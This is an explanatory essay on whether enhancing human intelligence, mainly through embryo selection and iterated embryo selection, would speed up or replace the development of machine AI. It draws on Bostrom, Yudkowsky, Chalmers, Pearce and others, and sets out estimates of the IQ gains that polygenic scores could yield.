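# Would Enhancing Human Intelligence Speed Up the Development of Machine AI?

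## What was the claim, and who made it?

Biological cognitive enhancement means raising human mental ability by acting on the body, through genetic selection or editing, drugs, nutrition or the removal of toxins such as lead. Machine AI means artificial intelligence running on computers, and in this debate mostly means future systems that match or surpass people at most mental work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, made the claim in a September 2014 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. He wrote that "human cognitive enhancement would hasten the day when machines overtake us", because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favoured enhancement, because he thought that having a more competent kind of human oversee the arrival of machine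 AI would, on balance, be worth having it arrive somewhat earlier.

Bostrom valued enhancement for its effect on the people who would build and supervise intelligent machines. In the same passage, he rejected the popular argument that smarter people might keep pace with those machines, because he held that the limits of information processing are far higher in a computer than in a biological cortex, even an enhanced one.

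His few sentences contain three claims, which other writers have accepted or rejected separately:

1. Useful enhancement is feasible. People can raise mental ability by enough, and soon enough, to change the pace of research (the feasibility claim).
2. Enhancement speeds machine AI more than it competes with it. Abler people bring the machines sooner, and do not make them unnecessary (the acceleration claim).
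3. Enhancement is worth having even so, because abler people would handle the arrival of machine AI better (the value claim).

In the article, Bostrom asserted acceleration and value and more or less assumed feasibility. He suggested that enhancement might come through "genetic engineering along with institutional innovations", the latter to improve collective intelligence and wisdom. Some of the competence he hoped for would therefore not show up in anyone's genes or test scores, and evidence about embryos or drugs can settle only part of the value claim. He did not say how much earlier "somewhat earlier" meant, so the acceleration claim gives a direction but not a size. He professed no strong opinion on when machine AI would arrive, and he cited a survey of AI researchers that gave a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

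### Superintelligence, paths and the control problem

The debate is about how superintelligence might first arise. In *Superintelligence*, a three-page essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) defined the term as a general intelligence far better than the best human brains in every cognitive field that matters. In *The Singularity*, a long philosophical analysis of the idea that intelligent machines would build still more intelligent ones, Chalmers (2010) defined it as a mind at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. A child enhanced to match the ablest scientist alive would fall well short of either standard, but could still greatly affect how fast other people reached it.

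Writers in this literature call each possible route a path, and they compare paths because the one taken may affect how safe the result is, as well as when it comes. In The Conversation, Bostrom described several paths to machine intelligence. Programmers might borrow the brain's basic computing principles without copying its details, which he called neuromorphic AI. They might work from mathematics, with little or no help from biology. They might rely on raw computing power, for instance by letting programs evolve. Or they might scan a preserved brain slice by slice and run the resulting map on a computer, which is whole brain emulation.

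He ranked these largely by how well the builders would understand what they had built. He ranked mathematics highest because it would more or less force them to understand it. He ranked neuromorphic AI and brute force low because people who only half understood the system could succeed with either. He thought work on emulation was likely to lead to neuromorphic AI before emulation itself worked properly.

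Bostrom called enhancement perhaps the most attractive path to *machine* superintelligence, an indirect one on which people improve themselves first and then build the machine. Given that description, the claim that enhancement would speed up the development of machine AI is hardly surprising.

Bostrom wanted them to be good at solving the control problem, his name for the problem of ensuring that superintelligent agents would be safe and beneficial. Most researchers now call it alignment. The drawback of speeding up machine AI is that it leaves fewer years to solve this problem. Bostrom thought some of the best mathematicians of his own generation should start on it without waiting for anyone to be enhanced.

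### IQ points and standard deviations

Much of the argument uses IQ to measure intelligence. Test designers scale scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of their spread, is 15. On the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. Roughly one person in 740 scores 145 or higher, which is at least three SDs above average.

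Small shifts in the average greatly change how many people score very high. If everyone gained 30 points and the spread stayed the same, a score of 145 on the old scale would be only one SD above the new average. About one person in six would reach it, more than a hundred times the earlier share. This is why people who care about research output are interested in gains that would look modest in any one person.

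An IQ score measures a person's standing relative to other people, so a score of 145 does not mean 45% more of anything than a score of 100. The scores also may not track every ability the argument needs. Chalmers observed that a measure of intelligence might correlate closely with a capacity to calculate and less closely with a capacity for wisdom. If so, the acceleration claim is better supported than the value claim, because writing better algorithms plausibly draws on the abilities that tests capture, while judging when to hold back may draw on others.

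### What Bostrom's book concluded about biology

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published the same year as the article, compares the paths at length in its second chapter. *SRG 4*, an October 2014 summary for an online reading group on the book, gives the chapter's main conclusions on biological cognition. Existing measures such as better nutrition can bring modest gains. Genetic technologies might go much further and produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

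That second possibility depends mostly on two methods. Iterated embryo selection would fit many rounds of selection into a single human generation by turning cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, then using those to make new embryos to select from. "Spell-checking" would remove the harmful mutations that every human genome carries. Both methods were only proposals in 2014. Bostrom expected little from drugs.

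He was even less enthusiastic about brain-computer interfaces. Implants carry serious health risks, it is hard to improve on eyes and ears for getting information into the brain, and the brain itself would probably be the bottleneck even with a better channel. He thought organisations and networks of people could become more capable, and were already gradually doing so.

*SRG 4* reports that Bostrom expected biological enhancement and brain emulation to succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies, while the path to AI was less clear and might involve sudden jumps. But he also thought that most of the paths probably led to machine superintelligence in the end. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*, read him as defending AI, rather than the enhancement of human cognition, as the most plausible route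 because of the "enormous" advantages of digital minds, which can be copied, edited, and given more memory and processing power.

### Where the idea came from

The premise behind the acceleration claim goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off what he called an intelligence explosion. If enhanced people replace machines as the designers in the first round, something like Bostrom's claim follows. But it took surprisingly long for anyone to write that down, and the best-known texts before 2014 mostly treat enhancement as a rival to AI, a hope, or a preliminary step.

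Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed biological improvement of the human intellect as one of four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, is often remembered for judging "intelligence amplification" much easier than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. But the amplification he described came almost entirely from computers, through better interfaces, networked teams, people and programs playing chess together, and eventually direct links to the brain. It did not involve genes or drugs. He had hoped amplification would prove clearly safer than pure AI, but he was not convinced. One reader of his draft had pointed out that it might create a sinister elite, and Vinge added that a creature built from nothing could turn out more benign than one whose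 core evolved for "fang and talon". He came closest to the later claim, that enhanced people would bring AI forward, when he remarked that work on AI would often have uses in amplification, and vice versa, but he did not make that claim himself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked for years on how to make a powerful AI "Friendly", or reliably benevolent, when he wrote a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). In it he asked whether people could reach greater-than-human intelligence by enhancing humans before anyone built AI, and then whether that order would be desirable. He doubted that it was possible, because the brain did not evolve to be modified, regulators might well refuse to approve the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their field. He compared the task to enlarging a bird until it could do the work of a Boeing 747,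 which would be harder than building the aircraft from scratch.

Yudkowsky also made an argument against modest enhancement that later writers have not always addressed. People with an IQ of 140 already exist, so raising an average person to that level gives the world nothing new. Unless a technique produces a sane mind beyond the present human range, he argued, the same effort might do more if it went into finding a brilliant living person and setting them to work on the problem. This is a fair objection to enhancing a single person, but a weaker one to enhancing a whole population, because that would increase the number of brilliant people.

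He did not claim that enhancement would speed up AI development. He worried that a deranged augmented human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI, thereby conceding that enhanced people could build one, but he presented this as a danger from individuals and drew no conclusion about the pace of the field. He said he would be "pleasantly surprised" if augmented humans arrived and built a Friendly AI before anyone else had the chance. He refused to bet on it, because a plan that relied on enhancement would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than AI. He expected AI to be "the road we will end up taking".

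Chalmers allowed that genetic, pharmacological, surgical or even educational methods might produce brains more intelligent than any so far, and that people with such brains might then find further enhancements. He suspected that this process would be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose its own limits. At some point, either the enhancers would abandon the biological core or someone would design entirely new systems. He also thought that a world of enhanced or emulated humans might carry smaller risks, since such minds would probably keep broadly human values. This account places enhancement before machine superintelligence, but it doesn't establish whether enhancement would make the machines arrive sooner.

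In a 2009 essay, Bostrom called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, urged people to pursue enhancement vigorously, and said that machines might overtake biological brains in the longer run. If brain power limits the rate of development, more of it should speed up computer science along with everything else, but Bostrom did not draw that conclusion in the essay.

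One plain statement of the claim came as an objection on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people worried about AI. Participants were debating the philosopher Julian Savulescu's case for genetically enhancing humanity to avoid extinction. One of them proposed that 30 extra IQ points for everybody would save the world. Another replied that this could make AI arrive sooner, leaving less time for research on making it friendly, and could also speed up biological research that might lead to weapons. The first participant's partial answer was that recognising the danger takes a lot of intelligence, and that if hardly anyone recognises it, even a century is too short because no money or people will go to the problem.

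That exchange anticipated the later dispute. The objector and Bostrom agreed about acceleration, though the objector said only that it *could* happen. They disagreed about its value, since the objector thought it was a reason for doubt and Bostrom thought it was an acceptable drawback. Vinge and Yudkowsky had looked to enhancement as a possible alternative to pure AI, or as something that might succeed first. Neither they nor Chalmers argued that it would speed up machine AI, so they are not sources for that claim.

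Yudkowsky has since moved towards enhancement, now often called human intelligence amplification (HIA). The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, reports that Yudkowsky suggests it as a main way, perhaps the main way, to escape extinction by AI, assuming the world has first managed to delay the creation of such AI, if only precariously. That condition matters because abler people have less opportunity to speed up AI development while the delay holds. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, recommends augmenting humans as "a good path to pursue" but dismisses the older hope that they could ever compete with a superintelligence.

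## Why would enhancement hasten machine AI rather than replace it?

The reason Bostrom gave for the acceleration claim, that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, is only part of what the claim needs. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Computer hardware has a far higher ceiling than any brain, in speed and size, and people can copy and edit what runs on it.
2. Improving people takes a human generation per round, while improving software takes days or months.
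3. Abler people make faster progress in computer science.
4. Some of those abler people will work on AI.

The facts about hardware and generations show only that machines would eventually surpass people. They would still be true if every enhanced person became a surgeon, but machine AI might then arrive no sooner than it would without enhancement. To show that enhancement would hasten machine AI, Bostrom must also show that enhanced people would be better at the relevant research and that some of them would do it. These two conditions would not be enough on their own either, because if hardware could not improve much beyond the human level, enhanced people would speed up computer science without machines ever overtaking them.

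The argument also depends on a premise Bostrom left unstated, that everyone else would keep trying to build AI much as they would have anyway. The most interesting objections are to this premise.

### How far brains and machines can go

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that lists ten advantages of digital minds, including faster computation and communication. A microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster than neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second. Computers can communicate optically at the speed of light, while nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less.

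Slow signals also limit how large a brain can be. Bostrom calculated that if any two parts of a brain had to be able to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain could be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet. The biological limit is still some eighty times the volume of a human brain, which is roughly 1.3 litres. The skull and the body's energy supply, which he also mentioned, stop brains from growing long before signal speed does.

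The factor of ten million is misleading as a measure of how fast an AI thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* examines the delays in the A100, an Nvidia AI chip. Fetching data and starting each job take time, so even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds. One that uses the chip efficiently takes at least roughly 100 microseconds, and a modern model chains many of them together. A neuron fires at most once every 5,000 microseconds, enough time for only about fifty efficient multiplications in a row. The comparison is rough, since one multiplication does far more work than one neuron, but it suggests that AI's advantage in speed of thought is much smaller than clock rates imply.

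The ability to copy and edit software does not depend on clock rates, and it probably matters more here than speed does. A programmer can change a parameter and observe the effect, which is much harder to do in a living brain. A copied program starts with everything the original had learned, while a child is born helpless and with none of its parents' knowledge. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of an AI synchronising their databases, so that each had whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour.

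He conceded in 2014 that the brain still compared favourably with computers in raw power, so his claim was about eventual limits. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim more boldly on the companion site to their book, where *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that the laws of physics permit minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people and can copy themselves and trade experiences. But the acceleration claim is about timing, and a high limit is not evidence of when anyone will get near it.

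### An intelligence explosion made of people

In the discussion under *SRG 4*, a participant rewrote I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with people in place of machines. In this version, someone who far surpassed everyone else at all intellectual work would also surpass them at improving people, and so could produce still better people, who would leave ordinary intelligence far behind. The participant then asked whether the argument still worked.

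One reply was that it worked about as well as the original. Others found weak points. One participant objected that even a person three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field at once, because a life is too short and a memory too small. Another imagined an ultraintelligent wasp that was far better than other wasps at everything wasps do but still could not build a simple computer, so being the best of one's kind may not be enough to produce something better.

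The point about specialisation weakens Good's definition more than it weakens the feedback loop, since a group of enhanced people could divide the work. Specialisation is still a bigger problem for people than for machines, because copies of a program could share what each had learned.

The larger difference is how long each round of improvement takes. Pearce (2012) makes the fullest case for the biological loop in the chapter *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He predicts that our descendants will be superintelligent and disputes that software will simply replace us. Yet he concedes that gains passed from parents to children would build up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, a change he calls momentous but "not a Biosingularity".

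Pearce thought progress would be fast because people would edit their own genes as adults, with software to help them, and then use their improved minds to plan the next edit. He recognised that testing would be difficult, since proper trials in a long-lived species would take decades and almost everyone is genetically unique, which makes results hard to compare. He described mice that learned better after researchers gave them extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor, but that were also more sensitive to pain. A person with the same edit might try to correct this with a second one, and the number of possible interactions would grow quickly. Pearce expected amateurs to skip the official trials, which would shorten each round of editing, but only because people would go ahead without yet knowing the edits' effects.

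| Who or what improves | What one round involves | Length of a round | Rounds in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, through their genes | A child grows up, trains and starts research | About 25 years | 2 |
| Adults, through gene editing | People make an edit and test it over the long term | Decades | 2 at most |
| Software | A team writes, trains and tests a new version | Days to months | 100, at six months each |

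The 25 years in the first row are the maturation lag, the time between an intervention at conception and the start of that person's research career. Iterated embryo selection would not shorten this lag. It fits several rounds of selection into laboratory time, but each cycle of the loop still requires an enhanced person old enough to do some of the designing. Faster selection would increase the gain from each 25-year cycle, but not the number of cycles.

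Small gains compound over many rounds. If each version of a program improved on the last by only 1%, a hundred versions would multiply its performance by about 2.7. To match that, each of two human generations would have to improve on the one before by about 64%. Nobody can measure the ability of people and programs on a single scale, and the gains may not stay constant. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated the growth rate from reinvesting cognitive gains as an open problem. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, the improvement of either people or programs could stall.

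The two loops are also linked, because better brains would speed up improvement in machines as long as people supply most of the ideas for each new version of the software. An enhanced scientist able to work on either project could see the result of a change to a program within months, but would wait most of a career to learn what a change to an embryo had done. Some would choose to work on embryos anyway, but it is hard to see why all of them would. After a generation or so, the biological version of Good's process therefore seems likely to lead to the one he originally described, in which machines design better machines.

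In Pearce's faster route, self-editing adults would rely on AI to simulate the effects of their edits, and he wrote that smarter AI would give people greater opportunities to improve themselves. Anyone pursuing his programme would therefore want better AI, and might pay for it. Pearce thought the AI involved would remain a narrow tool, partly because he doubted that digital computers could be conscious. But a machine could overtake people at research without being conscious, so this doubt is weak support for his forecast.

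### From abler people to earlier AI

Some evidence suggests that extra ability still helps people who already have a lot of it. *SRG 4* cites research on people in the top 1% of quantitative ability, which found that differences in cognitive performance predicted differences in their later careers. The direction of the effect is easier to defend than its size, though, because career success is not the same as speed of research. The summary also leaves for further work the question of how much better someone with an IQ of 150 is at programming than someone with an IQ of 120.

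The effect also depends on how much AI development needs new ideas. In The Conversation, Bostrom pointed out that researchers already had code for a superintelligent agent, a model called AIXI, which would work given a physically impossible amount of computing power. Better hardware alone will never make it practical. Someone has to find a method that needs far less computation, and abler people should find one faster. But he also thought that massive amounts of hardware could partly substitute for deep insight. Where that happens, developers mostly wait for chips, electricity and money, and a cleverer researcher saves them less time.

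*HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list by tsvibt of reasons why amplifying human intelligence might be dangerous, makes a similar distinction within AI research. Some research scales up ideas that already work, using large data centres and a great deal of money. Other research looks for new ideas and may need only ordinary computers. tsvibt expects enhancement to give the search for new ideas the larger direct boost, because that research lacks hard ideas. Large-scale development would benefit less directly, through having the salaries and prestige to recruit enhanced people once they exist.

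The easiest premise to accept is that some enhanced people would work on AI. It does not require most of them to do so, or even an unusually large share. Clever people already go into the field, and tsvibt suggests that technical, ambitious, puzzle-like work may especially attract them. He warns that he does not believe everything on his list as he states it. But in his earlier essay in favour of enhancement, he also grants that if there were many more smart people, many of them would work on making AI more capable.

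His list includes one way enhancement could speed up AI before any enhanced child has grown up. AI developers might hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace them as leaders of the field or find ways to stop them. A government might likewise push AI harder if a rival had an enhancement programme and refused to share it. Nobody has shown that either would happen, and developers who expect to succeed within a few years have little reason to worry about people who would still be young children by then. But because either could happen, the maturation lag does not entirely rule out acceleration.

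### Could enhanced people remove the reason to build AI?

tsvibt, whose real name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, set out the case for the opposite effect in November 2025. It does not require him to deny that machines have a higher ceiling. People who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most mental work, usually justify it by what it would provide: cures for diseases, longer lives, new science, cheap energy and housing, even better films. If millions of geniuses were already providing these things, tsvibt argues, there would be less reason to gamble on a machine that he expects to kill everyone. "In general, human intelligence can replace hypothetical AGI."

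He distinguishes the motive for building AGI from the public justification. A company might want to build it for reasons such as profit or prestige, but would find it harder to defend the project by promising to cure cancer if enhanced scientists were well on the way to curing it.

tsvibt thinks abundance would also help because a richer society could spend more on monitoring AI research and would have more capacity to negotiate treaties. It might also treat very clever children better. He suspects that some of them turn to AI because they grew up bullied or without peers, and so came to prefer ambitious projects they could pursue alone. If they had plenty of equally clever friends, they might prefer doing science together to building an AI to do it. He admits that this is quite speculative.

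His evidence for the general tendency is that life has improved over several centuries, with less war, better health and more generous welfare, possibly because industry made people richer. That wealth also paid for computers and AI research, so history does not clearly support the idea that richer societies turn away from AI.

The time enhanced children would take to grow up is a serious problem for this argument. The abundance tsvibt describes would require millions of enhanced adults, who would need time to make discoveries after they had trained. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant thought that $200 million to $1 billion might produce strong genetic methods within five or ten years. Adding 25 years for the children to grow up puts the first research careers 30 to 35 years away, and the participant expected few parents to take part at first. Another guessed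 about 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before attempting larger changes in the next. The usual reasons for building AI would still apply throughout that time.

A credible promise of enhancement might do some good sooner. A government considering a ban on AGI could tell voters that enhanced people would still develop the cures, only later. The wait would be 30 years, though, which is a long time for someone who is already ill.

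Commercial incentives are at least as great an obstacle. A company can own a program, run thousands of copies and sell their work at all hours, whereas an enhanced scientist expects a salary and may leave for a competitor. Much of the demand for AI is also for ordinary work, such as answering customers or writing routine software. A supply of geniuses would do little to meet that demand, and automating this work would be just as profitable even if they cured cancer.

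tsvibt's argument does have some economic force. If brilliant researchers became plentiful, they would presumably be cheaper to hire, and a machine that replaced them would earn less. But AI companies could hire them cheaply as well, which would lower the cost of building the machine. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger. The argument is more persuasive about politics than about markets, because it gives governments a reason to restrict AI but gives a company little reason to stop on its own.

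### Biological superintelligence as a substitute

A more direct proposal is to skip AGI and build a superintelligence with the design of a human brain. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a solution to AI safety that avoids the problems of alignment and control entirely, provided it comes before AGI.

The post defines "biological" by how a mind works, whatever it is made of. It counts brain emulations, brain implants, AI that copies the brain's architecture in software, and organic brains enlarged or improved by genetic engineering. Emulations and brain-like AI run on computers, so by the usual definition anyone who built them would have built machine AI. Bostrom also expected work on emulation to lead first to brain-like AI, which its makers might only partly understand. Emulations and brain-like AI therefore would not replace machines with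 people, and they probably would not avoid the control problem either.

Engineered brains are a real alternative, but they bring back the maturation lag. A commenter on the post thought genetic engineering could probably raise intelligence, but that altering embryos would be too slow to help. Altering adults would be harder and would achieve less. The post expresses the hope that AI below the human level could speed up the biology. Perhaps it could, but it could also speed up AI research, where a team can test a result without waiting for anyone to be born.

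Investors would similarly find the software the most attractive part of the post's definition, because they could copy and sell it. The proposal needs somebody to fund the slow, organic version and hold back the faster one, but it doesn't explain who would do either.

### When enhancement hastens AI, competes with it, or does neither

The answer depends most on when machine AI arrives. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a March 2026 proposal, noted that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. If AGI arrived within 15 years, enhancement could neither replace it nor hasten it, except through the hurry that tsvibt worries about. *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, by an advocate of genetic enhancement, calls this timing problem a very common objection.

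If enhanced people start work before machine AI exists, their effect depends on why it does not exist yet. If researchers have been free to pursue it and have failed because the problem needs better ideas, enhanced people would be well suited to supply those ideas, companies would have good reason to hire them, and Bostrom's claim would hold. A long technical delay would give enhancement time to matter, but enhancement would still hasten machine AI rather than replace it.

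Enhancement can compete with AI only if something other than the difficulty of building AI holds it back, most plausibly a law or treaty that governments enforce. Enhanced people could then provide many of the benefits that AI's supporters had promised, which could make the restriction easier to keep. Without such a restriction, tsvibt's millions of geniuses would include many AI researchers. Yudkowsky's case for enhancement also assumes that something has delayed AI, but as tsvibt understands him, he mainly hopes that very smart people would solve alignment, not make AI unnecessary.

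Enhancement would take effect sooner if it worked on adults. A commenter replied to tsvibt's list that brain implants or signalling molecules might in theory work much faster than genetic selection. If they did, enhancement could matter even if machine AI were only ten or fifteen years away, and its first users might include scientists already working on AI.

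## How much could genetic selection raise ability, and how soon?

The feasibility claim is easiest to test for embryo selection, because researchers can estimate both how large the gain would be and when it could arrive. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, and they can choose the one with the best genetic prediction for a trait. Selection doesn't alter any genes, so the gain comes only from choosing among children the couple could have had anyway, instead of leaving the choice to chance.

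### How a clinic ranks embryos

Doctors give a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, then collect the eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. After a few days, technicians take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. They then calculate each embryo's polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimated those effects in earlier studies by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. The clinic transfers the highest-scoring embryo to the womb and, if no birth follows, transfers the one with the next highest score.

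Clinics already use this procedure to avoid diseases with a single genetic cause, such as Huntington's, for which the test is nearly conclusive. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, so a score can only shift the odds. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began in 2016, points out that a score can be useful without forecasting a child's IQ, because it only has to pick out the better embryo from a small batch. Similarly, a football fan may be able to predict which team will win a match without predicting by how much.

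### The size of the gain

The expected gain, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is the product of three quantities:

gain = (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws) × (SD of the trait's genetic values among sibling embryos) × (correlation between prediction and true genetic value within families)

The first quantity depends only on *n*, the number of embryos. It is the average size of the largest of *n* numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. That average is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

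The standard deviation (SD) available to selection among siblings is smaller than the 15 IQ points of the whole population, because siblings have the same parents and selection can only work on genetic differences. Suppose that genes account for half of the population's variance in IQ, which is 15 squared, or 225, and that their effects simply add together. About half of that genetic variance lies between siblings in the same family. This leaves a variance of about 56, or an SD of 7.5 points.

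The third quantity is 1 if the score ranks siblings perfectly and 0 if it is useless.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 7.5 points |

Most of the later debate started from the estimates in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blogger's account of the paper, they also used an SD of 7.5 and simulated 10 million couples. They found an average gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, which agrees with the formula.

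Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Once a couple has a hundred, the next one has only about a 1% chance of beating them all, and would probably do so by very little. A thousand embryos would give only about twice the gain of ten. A better score, by contrast, raises the gain in direct proportion to the correlation. Researchers usually report accuracy as the share of variance that a score explains, which is the square of a correlation, so doubling the gain requires quadrupling that share. On the assumptions above, a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a score that explains about 8% of the variance in IQ.

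### What Shulman and Bostrom expected

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) predicted "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts over the next 50 years" from embryo selection alone, with larger effects possible over several generations. It also described human capital, the skills and abilities of a population, as a major input to scientific progress, so the predicted effects would extend to research as well as incomes. Fifty years is only long enough for two generations to mature. Children selected as embryos in the 2020s could be doing research by 2064, but their own selected children would at best be starting out.

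Uptake limits the effect as much as biology does. Branwen put the share of American parents using IVF at about 1% in 2016 and doubted that selection could reach much more than 10% of the population while it depended on IVF. If 1% of children gained 4.6 points, the national average would rise by about a twentieth of a point, and if 10% did, it would rise by about half a point. The average understates the effect on the number of top scientists, but even that effect would be small at first.

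Public attitudes might change faster than the technology. In *Genetic Interventions*, a set of slides for a talk, Bostrom cited American polls in which the share of respondents who said they would use IVF if they were infertile rose from 18% in 1969 to 53% in 1978, after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. A 2004 survey found 68% approval for selecting embryos to avoid a fatal childhood disease, but only 28% for selecting for strength or intelligence. The IVF precedent is encouraging for advocates but imperfect, because IVF gave infertile couples a child they could not otherwise have had, while selection for intelligence offers most couples a few IQ points in exchange for an expensive and unpleasant procedure.

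### Why iterated selection promised so much more

Ordinary embryo selection can only choose among the combinations of genes that one couple happens to produce. Breeders of plants and animals get much further because they select again in every generation, and with people that would take centuries. Iterated embryo selection (IES), which Shulman first described in 2009, would do the breeding in a laboratory. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes the four steps from the 2014 paper, which amount to this:

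1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

Only embryos from the last round grow into people. Ten rounds at six months each would take five years, compared with at least 250 years for ten human generations.

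If every round added as much as choosing the best of ten does in the table, ten rounds would add 46 points with a correlation of 0.4, and 115 with perfect prediction. These totals don't account for selection using up the genetic differences it works on. The score would also become less accurate, because most of the variants in it are only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that affect ability, and each round of reproduction breaks some of those links. No one knows whether effects measured in ordinary people still add up in someone far outside the normal range. Even so, a fraction of these gains would be far more than one round of selection could give, and they were the main basis for the suggestion in Bostrom's book that an average person might one day be smarter than anyone who has yet lived.

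They were also why people who worried about AI became interested in reproductive medicine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation where Shulman had worked, announced the paper in a post on its website. MIRI's *New Paper* describes IES as perhaps the only way to amplify intelligence, apart from brain emulation, with effects large enough to substantially change the odds of a good outcome from AI.

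The method had serious drawbacks even in theory. Shulman and Bostrom warned that repeated crossing would cause inbreeding unless the programme started with many donors or used much of its selective power to remove harmful variants. Either way, the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Parents could ask for a final cross with their own cells, but Branwen thought this would undo most of the work. He estimated that a programme would cost between $1 million and $100 million, too much for one family but affordable if many families used its embryos.

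Nobody could reliably carry out the second laboratory step on the list, turning human embryonic stem cells into working eggs and sperm, and without it there can be no second round of selection. Shulman and Bostrom described research on this step as making rapid progress. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, still names it as the main technical obstacle.

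### How well scores work in practice

The first careful test of ordinary selection was discouraging. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used the DNA of 919 young Greek men who had already taken cognitive tests. They paired the genomes at random to stand in for couples and simulated the embryos each pair might have produced. Their polygenic score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points on average, and choosing the best of five, a typical number from one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5. At that level of accuracy, the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points for the best of ten, which is slightly too high.

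These are gains in *predicted* IQ, and a child's actual IQ may differ a great deal from the prediction. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which the genetic score explains 15% of the variance in IQ. With average parents and ten embryos, the chosen child's expected IQ would be 106, but the 95% range would run from 88 to 125, with about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. The researchers also studied 28 large families with grown children, treating the siblings as if they had been a batch of embryos. In most of these families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest, although scores for height were more than five times as accurate as those for IQ.

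This uncertainty matters a lot to parents but much less to the claim that enhancement would speed up AI development. If a million couples used selection with an expected gain of 3 points per child, the errors would largely cancel out and the children would average about 3 points higher. The bigger obstacle to speeding up research is that the average gain is so small.

Polygenic scores have improved since 2019. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt cites one that explains more than 12% of the variance in IQ. By the formula, selecting the best of ten embryos with that score would gain about 5.7 IQ points, if the score predicts IQ as well among siblings as among unrelated people.

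A genetic score probably predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people. Parents pass on genes and also provide a home, so a variant may be associated with high test scores partly because of the homes in which its carriers grow up. Siblings usually share a home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. The scholarly article *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* makes this point and adds that links between genes and traits may change if the environment does. A score built from today's adults might therefore work less well for children who grow up in the 2040s.

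Sceptics and advocates differ most over how much accuracy remains within families. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, relies on a large study of siblings which estimated that common genetic variants account for 14% of the variance in IQ within families. The essay treats this as a ceiling for any score from the usual kind of genetic study, however large the study, and puts the accuracy of the score then available at 4.9%. By the formula, choosing among ten embryos would gain about 6 points with a perfect version of such a score and about 3.6 with the 4.9% score. Branwen had calculated a ceiling of 9 points because he started from studies of unrelated people in which common variants explained at least 33% of the variance.

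The lower ceiling is better suited to embryo selection because it comes from sibling studies. But it may be somewhat too low, since short or unreliable IQ tests understate the genetic effect. Branwen thought that better testing would raise his own 33% to more than 44%. Better testing could also raise the 14% from sibling studies, but only a very large correction would bring it to the 50% behind the table's 11.5 points.

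### What companies offer, and what they leave out

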